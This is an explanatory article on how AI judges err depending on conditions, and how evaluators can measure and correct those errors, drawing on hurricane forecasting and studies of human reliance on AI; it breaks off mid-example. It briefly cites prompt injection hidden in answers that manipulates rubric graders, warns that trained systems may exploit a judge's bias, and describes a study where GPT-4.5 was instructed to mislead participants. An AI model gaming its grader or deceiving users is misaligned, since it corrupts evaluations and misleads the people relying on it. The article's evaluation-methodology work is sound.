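# How to account for condition-dependent biases in automated AI judges

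## What is an AI judge, and when does its bias depend on conditions?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. It reads a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Developers turned to AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, work badly on questions with many good answers.

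AI judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not all cancel out. A judge may consistently pass wrong answers or mark down good ones. The size of this error often varies, and it can depend on the subject, the length of the answer, the language or the system under test. When it varies, an evaluator can't correct for it by measuring it once and subtracting it.

### What a judge does

In the simplest form of judging, the judge passes or fails an answer by checking it against a reference answer (a solution known or believed to be right) or a rubric (a written list of criteria). In *EvalMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI systems, the judge sees the query, the correct answer and the system's response, and marks the response correct or wrong. Having a reference can make a judge much more accurate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot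 Arena*, found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials. The figure fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem alone and then saw its own solution as a reference.

A judge can also give a numerical score, such as 1 to 10, or award points against a rubric, as in a school exam. Or it can read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this choice to ranking a longer list.

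Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring each one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys recovered the order of quality levels almost perfectly by comparing pairs, but barely at all by scoring with a rubric. An automated grader also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared pairs. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), and a comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough.

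The form also affects which errors are possible, since only a judge that sees two answers side by side can favour whichever comes first. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) points out that most research on judge reliability comes from pairwise comparison, and that assigning points under fixed criteria is a different situation for the known biases of order, length and self-preference. Instructions hidden inside an answer can still manipulate rubric-based graders, and did so in 56.9% of attacks on average in an experiment that *SoK* cites.

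Benchmarks now use AI judges to score long reports and other work that has no answer key. Developers use them to decide whether to switch to a new model. A judge can also serve as a reward model in training, where the system learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, warn that bias is especially troublesome in this role, because the system may learn to exploit it instead of improving its answers. Safety tests also rely on judges; *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, uses one to label undesirable behaviour in the responses of AI systems.

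### How the practice began

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of the approach, when several groups had already started using GPT-4 in place of human raters. They collected about 3,000 expert votes on 80 two-turn questions and compared them with GPT-4's choices. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, which did much to justify using GPT-4 as a judge.

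The same study described three biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. When two similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. The researchers padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained, and Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The third is self-preference, which the researchers called self-enhancement bias. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but the data were too limited to settle whether this was favouritism.

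Those numbers are now out of date. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on two older judges and five from 2026. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for the two older judges, and at most 6 more for the newer ones. The newer judges also tend to penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. Yet *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found all three biases in judges that handle images as well as text. Whether a language model prefers longer answers therefore depends on the model and on what it is judging, so an evaluator can't assume that it does.

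### What counts as an error

Evaluators check a judge's verdict against a reference label, which is the verdict they treat as correct. The label usually comes from human experts, but sometimes from an answer key or a stronger model. It differs from a reference answer, which is text the judge reads while grading. A calibration set consists of cases that have both a judge verdict and a reference label, and evaluators use it to estimate how often the judge errs.

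Some of a judge's error is noise. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the 2026 judges in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when it received the same prompt again. Random flips make a single verdict less dependable, but if they go equally often in each direction, they cancel out in an average over many cases. Bias is an average error in one direction, and more cases do not remove it. If a judge passes 74% of a system's answers when 60% are right, its pass rate will still be very close to 74% after a hundred thousand answers, and the larger sample will make that wrong figure look more precise.

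Zhou and colleagues define bias more narrowly. They call a judge biased when something irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting, changes its verdict. If the judge misses a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, they call that a "judgment error". The distinction is useful for repairing the judge, but it matters less for the accuracy of a reported score, because a judge that regularly misses mistakes inflates the score whatever the reason.

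For pass-or-fail grading, two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Youden's index, written J, combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart. J also works for pairwise choices if "system A wins" replaces "correct". For numerical scores, the simplest counterpart is the average gap between the judge's score and the reference score.

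Plain agreement with human labels is more commonly reported, but it can be badly misleading. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on faulty student programs. Most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96%, but their specificity was typically below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this leniency had little effect on agreement. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts on about 91% of such cases but have a J of only 0.21. A judge that passed everything would agree more often, 92.5% of the time, but have a J of 0.

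Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, slightly less than in the previous example. Per 100 answers, humans called 72 correct, of which the judge passed 61.2, and 28 incorrect, of which it failed 27.1. Its sensitivity was therefore 0.85, its specificity 0.97 and its J 0.82. This judge was much more informative than the one in the previous example, and most of its errors were correct answers that it failed. Judges can also err in different directions on the same task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test built around human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth did the reverse.

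*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calls for measuring false-accept and false-reject rates against trusted labels to find out where a judge errs and in which direction. These rates are the complements of specificity and sensitivity, respectively.

### Human labels are fallible too

All of this treats the reference label as the truth, but the people who supply the labels disagree with each other. When an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgment, and in 34% of these cases the expert was willing to switch. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond when users disagree with them, the judge and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.52 on the hardest distinction, while two human coders reached 0.54. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.) *Beyond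 Social Pressure* (2026) also found that the judge agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other, though both kappas were lower. On 30 items, kappa was 0.395 between humans and 0.405 to 0.469 between humans and the judge. When two labels are this hard to tell apart, some of what looks like judge error comes from ambiguity in the labels.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can also depend on which human it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The annotators labelled different samples, so the gap doesn't come only from differences in their judgment, but some of it seems to. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attributed to the model's stricter reading of what counts as overstated.

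A majority vote among experts doesn't solve the problem. *SoK* describes a study of Thai bar-exam answers in which three examiners split over a point that the grading rules left open. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Those judges look excellent when compared with a majority label, but their scores don't show an evaluator whether reasonable graders might differ.

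I don't think the evidence shows that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

When two people disagree, their errors may go in different directions and largely cancel in an average, while the errors of a judge with the same rate of disagreement all go one way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges with high agreement could still produce far too many false findings of a difference between systems. On rating-scale data, for most measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding stayed high when agreement was 0.90 and returned to its normal level only above 0.99.

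### An example with short and long answers

A condition is any feature of a case that the judge's errors may depend on. The judge's bias profile is a table of its measured errors for each condition. An invented example shows why this breakdown matters.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions briefly and 1,000 at length, and is right 60% of the time on both. On short answers the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. On long answers it has 0.90 and 0.50, perhaps because a mistake is easier to miss in the middle of a long text. The pass rate is the share of right answers that the judge passes plus the share of wrong answers that slip through:

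pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Short answers: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

Long answers: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74

| | Short answers | Long answers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 570 of 600 | 540 of 600 | 1,110 of 1,200 |
| Wrong answers passed | 40 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 240 of 800 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
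| Pass rate | 61% | 74% | 67.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 |

The last column shows the judge overstating accuracy by 7.5 points, which is correct only for an equal mix of short and long answers. The judge overstates accuracy by 1 point on short answers and 14 points on long ones. If two systems are both right 60% of the time, but one writes 90% short answers and the other 90% long ones, the judge passes 62.3% of the first system's answers and 72.7% of the second's. That is a gap of more than ten points between equally accurate systems.

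The bias also depends on the system's true accuracy. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same judge would pass 86.5% of short answers and 86% of long ones. It would now understate accuracy in both conditions, and it would be almost impossible to tell from the pass rates that the judge handles the two so differently. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that an imperfect judge overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below a certain threshold and understates it above that threshold. Here the threshold is about 67% for short answers and 83% for long ones.

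Real judges need not behave like this one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) measured a judge's accuracy at 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones. Chen and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 without a rubric or reference. It matched the experts on 75% of comparisons of the content of scientific surveys, which averaged nearly 29,000 tokens (word fragments), but on only 51% of comparisons of medical reviews about a sixth as long. The two sets of comparisons also differed in the kind of text and the quality being judged, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone. The *EvalMem* judge made few errors, but some were on over-long answers that mixed the correct value with outdated details. An evaluator therefore has to check whether length matters for each judge and task.

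### What an evaluator can do about it

An evaluator who knows the judge's bias profile can keep every verdict and correct the total, using the 74% pass rate on long answers to recover the true 60%. This works only if the judge's error rates still hold for the answers under test. Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are much the same across the systems it grades, which they call a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption and suggest using separate rates for short and long responses where it fails. Even a perfect correction doesn't change the individual verdicts. The judge passed 740 long answers, 200 of them wrong, and the corrected total does not show which 200. The corrected total is enough to rank systems, but it doesn't help when each verdict serves as a reward in training.

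In selective evaluation, the evaluator accepts the judge's verdicts on short answers and sends the long ones to a human or a stronger judge. The share decided, which is the fraction of cases where the judge's verdict stands, is one half in the example. If the human labels are right, the combined estimate is 60.5%. However, 70 of the 1,000 verdicts on short answers are still wrong, and the evaluator has to pay for 1,000 human labels.

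Sometimes neither option works. The evaluator may have no reference labels for long answers and no money to get them, or J may be so close to 0 that the pass rate barely changes with the true accuracy. It is then sensible to report the result for short answers and make no claim about long ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* holds that nobody should base a statistical claim on uncorrected judge scores alone. A developer who reads the failed answers to look for bugs isn't making a statistical claim, so a much worse judge is acceptable.

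## How do people use a tool whose errors they know?

Hurricane forecasters have long worked with tools whose errors depend on the case. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency that forecasts hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, consults more than a dozen computer models. Some predict a storm's path well but its strength badly, and others are good one day ahead but poor five days ahead. The forecasters know this from years of records and are good at weighing the models accordingly, which is close to how an evaluator would like to use a judge's bias profile. In experiments, however, people working alone with an AI system that is wrong in a regular way mostly adjust for its errors badly, unless they learn the right answers as they go.

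### A bias profile for hurricane models

While a storm is active, the NHC issues a forecast every six hours. It gives the storm's position and highest sustained wind at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the agency compares each forecast with the "best track", its final reconstruction of what the storm did. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (about 1.15 ordinary miles). Intensity error is the gap between predicted and actual wind speed, in knots.

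Many of the older models are physics-based, which means they start from current conditions and solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. The best known are the US Global Forecast System (GFS) and the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Google DeepMind's model instead learned patterns from past weather. Freedman (2025) explains in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that this model runs many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results helps forecasters decide how far to trust it. The NHC first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025.

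The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' average errors for that season on identical sets of forecasts. HCCA, in the table below, is a consensus of several other models.

| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | European physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 24 h (nautical miles) | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 |
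| Atlantic track, 72 h | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic track, 120 h | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 24 h | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 72 h | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 120 h | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 136.1 |
| Atlantic intensity, 24 h (knots) | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Atlantic intensity, 72 h | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 29.6 |
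| Atlantic intensity, 120 h | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 24 h | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 72 h | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 20.3 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 120 h | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 26.0 |

No forecast is best in every case. DeepMind's track error in the Atlantic was 18% lower than the official forecast's at 72 hours but slightly higher at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind did best at long range, with a track error 22% lower than the official forecast's at 120 hours. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic from 24 to 96 hours, but less accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

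The European physics model's errors are the easiest to work around. Its forecasts of a storm's path were respectable, but its intensity forecasts in the eastern Pacific were worse at every lead time than a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the historical record. A forecaster can use the model's path forecasts and ignore its intensity forecasts. This selective trust works partly because a forecaster always knows in advance whether the question is about path or intensity.

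Raw errors also depend on how difficult the storms were, so the NHC measures skill against the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic, official 120-hour forecasts of storm intensity were more skillful in 2025 than in 2020–2024, even though their average error rose from 13.6 to 20.4 knots. The baseline error rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the official error went from 32% below the baseline to 46% below it. Likewise, an evaluator who finds that a judge makes more errors on a new test can't conclude from that alone that the judge is worse, because the new test may be harder to grade.

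### How a corrected consensus works

The simplest consensus is an average of several models' forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues describe a more complex one, HCCA (the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Corrected Consensus Approach), which combines models according to their past performance and tries to correct their biases. A simplified version with two models and invented numbers shows the principle.

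1. Collect past errors. For each model and lead time, the designer sets old forecasts beside what the storms did. Suppose that at 72 hours model A's winds were 8 knots too low on average and model B's were 2 knots too high.
2. Remove the average error. For a new storm, model A predicts 92 knots and model B predicts 132. The corrected forecasts are 100 and 130.
3. Set the weights. Even after this correction, past errors scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 knots for model A and 20 for model B. If the two models' errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/10² and 1/20², which gives 0.8 and 0.2.
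4. Combine. 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 130 = 106 knots. A plain average of the uncorrected forecasts would have given 112.
5. Repeat this for every lead time, and separately for track and intensity, because both the bias and the scatter differ.

The combined forecast has an expected scatter of √(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 20²), or about 8.9 knots. That is slightly better than model A alone, so even the much worse model helps. The gain shrinks if both models tend to go wrong on the same storms. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says he values combining AI and physics-based models because they make different types of errors.

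Forecasters also correct for errors they can already see in a model's forecast of the current storm. The noon run of the GFS finishes about an hour after the NHC has released its noon forecast. So the agency takes the run from six hours earlier, smooths it, and shifts the whole forecast so that its prediction for noon matches the storm's observed position and strength.

Subtracting an average error works only if that error stays about the same. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast's winds at 120 hours were 5.6 knots too low on average in 2020–2024 and 5.7 too low in 2025, so adding 5.6 knots throughout 2025 would have removed nearly all of the bias. In the Atlantic, they were 1.6 knots too low and then 8.8, so the same procedure would have removed less than a fifth of it. The Atlantic track bias at 120 hours also grew, from 11 nautical miles to 120, in nearly the same direction.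 The 2025 averages rest on only 64 forecasts, and forecasts made six hours apart for one storm tend to share their errors, so some of the jump may be due to which storms happened to form. The same chance variation would affect a correction applied to the next few storms.

### The cases that matter most

Average errors can hide poor performance in dangerous cases. Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's highest winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025 and accounted for about 10% of the forecasts. The NHC scores these cases with the critical success index:

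critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Correct predictions that nothing dramatic will happen don't count, because they are so common that they would dominate the score.

*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that the official forecast detected more of the season's rapid intensification than any of the real-time models and had a higher index. DeepMind's result was about the same as that of HWFI, a regional physics-based hurricane model, even though DeepMind's intensity error over all Atlantic forecasts at 72 hours was much smaller (14.6 knots, compared with 18.9 for HWFI). The preview used some preliminary data, but the full report also ranks the official forecast first on the index for 2023–2025, in both basins.

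The forecasters did this with Hurricane Melissa. When it was still in Category 1, the lowest of five, they predicted that it would reach Category 5, which they had never done for so weak a hurricane. Freedman reports that DeepMind's model gave them unusual confidence in that prediction, which they made almost three days before the storm struck Jamaica. They relied heavily on the model but did not copy it, and the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model's, including DeepMind's, at nearly every lead time.

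Human judgment doesn't always improve on the tool. In 2025, DeepMind's model had smaller storm track errors than the official forecast at lead times of 12 to 96 hours in the Atlantic and 36 to 120 hours in the eastern Pacific. Hogsett says in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but that wasn't true of these track forecasts.

Part of the explanation is that the NHC wants steady forecasts as well as accurate ones. From 2023 to 2025, its track forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the GFS, the European model or HCCA. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the agency knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials have trouble planning an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every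 six hours.

### When forecasters lean on the AI model

In October 2026 the NHC kept its first forecasts of Hurricane Isaias close to DeepMind's. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* quotes the agency's director, Michael Brennan, as saying that the physics-based models were inconsistent and the AI models had proved reliable so far. The NHC had also helped Google train the model, so its staff knew something about what the model could do. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models at first showed the storm heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

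Hogsett warns against judging a model by a single storm. He says the agency's staff test a tool before it affects any live decision, then watch it through many situations to learn its strengths and weaknesses. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's operations division, gives an example in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), saying that AI models seem good at quickly picking up shifts when a storm's steering winds are complicated. He adds that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next, and that specialists have to decide which ones best capture the current storm.

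Those flips happen with DeepMind's model too. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026, it had the lowest overall track error of any model and beat the official forecast. But its predictions jumped around far more, and James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner. Franklin had earlier found that the model had the lowest errors of any model in the 2025 Atlantic season, but he still called it harder to use, in some ways, than the GFS or the European model.

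Forecasters can do all this without knowing why the AI model errs. "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong," Lowry told KJZZ, and the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy said this made him uncomfortable. Evaluators are in much the same position with AI judges. The forecasters' experience suggests that a long record of errors can largely substitute for an explanation, as long as the record continues to apply.

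### The ranking changed in 2026

Franklin's figures up to September 6, 2026, published by Local 10, cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model, up to 30% below the official forecast's at five days. But HCCA now predicted intensity better than DeepMind, which did only about as well as the official forecast. In the Atlantic a year earlier, DeepMind's 72-hour intensity error had been about 3 knots smaller than HCCA's.

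The intensity ranking of DeepMind's model and HCCA may have reversed because of the mix of storms, rather than because either model got better or worse. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a quiet Atlantic and a very active Pacific, driven by a very strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). Isaias, in October, was the first Atlantic hurricane of the year, so Franklin's figures include no Atlantic storm that had reached hurricane strength. In the eastern Pacific, HCCA had already beaten DeepMind on intensity in 2025. The pooled ranking could therefore have reversed even if neither model's errors had changed within either ocean. In the same way, the two equally accurate systems in the earlier example came out ten points apart because they had different shares of long answers.

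The tools were also changing. CIRA (2026), a research institute that works with the NHC, reported in April that it and the NHC were rebuilding HCCA and the simpler consensus aids to include DeepMind's forecasts. Brown says the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its aids during 2026. If HCCA was one of them, part of HCCA's lead on intensity came from DeepMind's model. Google also had a newer version of its model.

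The European Centre's AI model shows how quickly knowledge of a bias can go out of date. In 2025 it predicted tracks well but underestimated storm strength so badly that a simple average of past storms would have done better. In August 2026 the developers added a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season. They corrected only the single-run version, so the ensemble version that professional forecasters prefer still had the old bias. Anyone who didn't check which version produced a forecast could have adjusted it too much or too little.

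### What makes this possible

Hurricane forecasters can use models whose errors they know mainly because of three features of their work. They learn where the storm went within five days. The NHC scores every forecast, including the bad ones, and if it issues a special advisory because the storm has done something unexpected, it keeps the original forecast in the statistics. Forecasters can also find out when a model has changed.

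*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for forecasts aimed at farmers. Providers would have to disclose expected version changes and any difference between the system they tested on past weather and the one now in operation. They should also score forecasts on a realistic schedule, such as every week, because a test covering only the days before known events can't count false alarms.

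An evaluator using an AI judge often has none of this by default. Later events won't show whether the judge graded an essay correctly. The evaluator has to pay for reference labels, decide which cases to label, and record the exact judge and instructions used.

### A good average that misleads

A forecast that scores well can still fail a particular user. Aitken and colleagues describe a "drizzle" bias in several leading AI weather models, which often predict a little rain on days that turn out dry. In their hypothetical example, an agriculture minister checks a model's rainfall error, finds it low, and sends the forecasts to farmers who need dry days for the harvest. The model predicts more than twice as many wet days as occur, so the farmers see hardly any chance to harvest.

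The usual score barely reflects this because it squares each error before averaging. Suppose 20 of 100 days are wet, and the forecast is off by 10 mm on each of them. It also predicts 1 mm of rain on 30 of the 80 dry days. The wet days contribute 20 × 10² = 2,000 to the sum of squared errors, and the false drizzle contributes 30 × 1² = 30. Removing the drizzle would lower the typical error, the square root of the average squared error, from 4.51 mm to 4.47 mm. But the farmer sees a forecast of 50 wet days instead of 20, including 30 of the 80 days on which harvesting was possible.

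If real rain nearly always exceeds 1 mm, the farmer could simply treat a forecast of 1 mm as dry. But nobody can think of this fix until someone has measured the error that matters for the decision.

The same paper describes a hypothetical flood model that predicted all of the last three floods, but also seven that never came. Its sensitivity is perfect, but the seven false alarms reduce its critical success index to 0.3. The lenient judges of student feedback described earlier had the same defect.

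### Telling people where the AI fails

People without the NHC's records can learn a tool's weak spots most directly by being told about them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 online participants, 16 of whom they later excluded. Each participant did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked without the AI, a second saw its answers, and a third saw its answers plus a warning on cases where it was weak, such as a statement that it was 20% accurate for that type of case.

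The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its errors exactly. Each participant classified 30 items. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 of them. The other ten were of two kinds, such as very short reviews or two similar woodpeckers, and the AI was 40% accurate on one kind and 20% accurate on the other. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall, though it was right on 73% of these 30 items.

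In two of the three tasks, people who received warnings were more accurate than people who worked alone. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and about 0 to 16 for birds. The difference was not significant for satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate.

These results are weaker than they sound. The most important comparison is between people who saw the AI's answers with warnings and people who saw them without, and the study found no significant difference in their overall accuracy in any task. The best evidence that warnings help comes from the woodpecker task, where people could tell the two species apart without help, did worse when they saw only the AI's frequently wrong answer, and recovered when a warning came with it.

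In the review task, people failed to make full use of the warnings. Each review was either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten flagged ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Copying the AI throughout would have given 73%, and participants with warnings averaged less than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Their own reading of a review was a poor substitute, since unaided participants got only 56% right.

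The pattern of an AI's errors also affects how well people work with it. Cabrera and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues of error boundaries, the lines between cases an AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. People worked best with an AI whose boundary was simple to describe and which failed predictably on the wrong side of it. For example, it is easy to remember that a tool is wrong about woodpeckers and to apply that knowledge. A tool that is wrong about some woodpeckers, in some lights, some of the time may have the same error rate but is much harder to work with.

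People also adjust too little for a bias that has been disclosed to them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar with advice from someone who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Participants who learned of this discounted the advice, but not by enough, and the disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more. Publishing an AI judge's error rates gives the judge no motive to exaggerate, but it might give developers a motive to train their systems to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

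### Learning from experience

People may discover a tool's errors by using it, even if nobody describes them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants gave in.

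| How often participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, feedback after each answer | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

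The first two rows come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third, which randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have conversations or see one-line hints. Without feedback, whether the assistant was reliable made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that students preferred the unreliable assistant.

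Feedback made a large difference, but participants still didn't adjust fully. After the assistant had given four wrong answers out of four, 61% of the unsure participants still accepted its fifth. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched because of uncertainty alone. But someone who had fully learned the pattern would have done the opposite of what the assistant advised, as in the review task.

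In the second experiment, people without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They had some sense that it was unreliable but didn't act on it. Even people with feedback were poor at working out why the assistant was wrong. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, though the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them.

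The conversation's persuasiveness was part of the problem. Participants relied on the assistant much less when it gave a one-line hint instead of a discussion, though the pattern was the same. Those with feedback followed the hint 25% of the time if the assistant had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. An evaluator who reads an AI judge's fluent explanation of its verdict may likewise be more easily persuaded than one who sees only "pass" or "fail". This is an extrapolation, since the study tested advice, not grading, but it is a reason to compare verdicts with reference labels before reading the explanations.

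The fourth experiment compared the assistant with human advisers and gave participants feedback throughout. It used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Across all the conversations, participants ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. With this feedback, people did respond to the AI's record. In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which were too close to distinguish.

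Practice with a tool may not improve how well people use or understand it, even when they get a score at the end. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II worked with an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others, and could choose when to use it. Their performance and their understanding of the helper did not improve significantly until the researchers explained its behaviour. Many players had brought firm but mistaken ideas from other game AIs. A game's score also combines the player's decisions with the helper's, so a bad result doesn't show which of them was at fault, or in which situation the helper failed.

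### Why the forecasters succeed

Expertise is part of the difference between the NHC and these participants, but probably not the largest part. The forecasters have tables of errors by lead time, ocean and type of forecast, built from hundreds of cases a year, so they don't have to notice a pattern from five conversations and remember it. They also leave much of the adjustment to arithmetic. HCCA subtracts a model's average error whether or not the model's latest forecast looks convincing. The participants in the review task had accurate error rates too, but they had to apply them by judgment, one review at a time, and did worse than a simple rule.

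An evaluator can copy both of these habits. People can create feedback when it doesn't arise naturally. Exam boards do this by having a second person score the same essay, and evaluators do it by buying reference labels. A formula can then correct the judge's pass rate, so no one has to rely on intuition to decide how much to doubt it.

Having an alternative to the tool is harder to copy. When the European model's wind speeds are useless, the NHC can use HCCA, DeepMind's model and several regional hurricane models, all with known records. A warning helped bird-watchers who could already tell the woodpeckers apart, but people who couldn't recognize a fake review had little else to rely on. An evaluator who knows that a judge is unreliable on long answers gains little if the only alternative is a second judge that misses the same mistakes.

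## How is a judge's bias measured?

An evaluator can build a table of a judge's errors in two main ways. In a perturbation test, the evaluator changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers or their claimed author, and counts how often the verdict changes. In a label-based test, the evaluator leaves the cases unchanged and compares the judge's verdicts with reference labels in each condition.

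### Perturbation tests

Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of answers, and experts have marked the better answer in each. The judge picks the better one in 160 pairs. The tester then adds an invented citation to the worse answer in every pair and runs the judge again.

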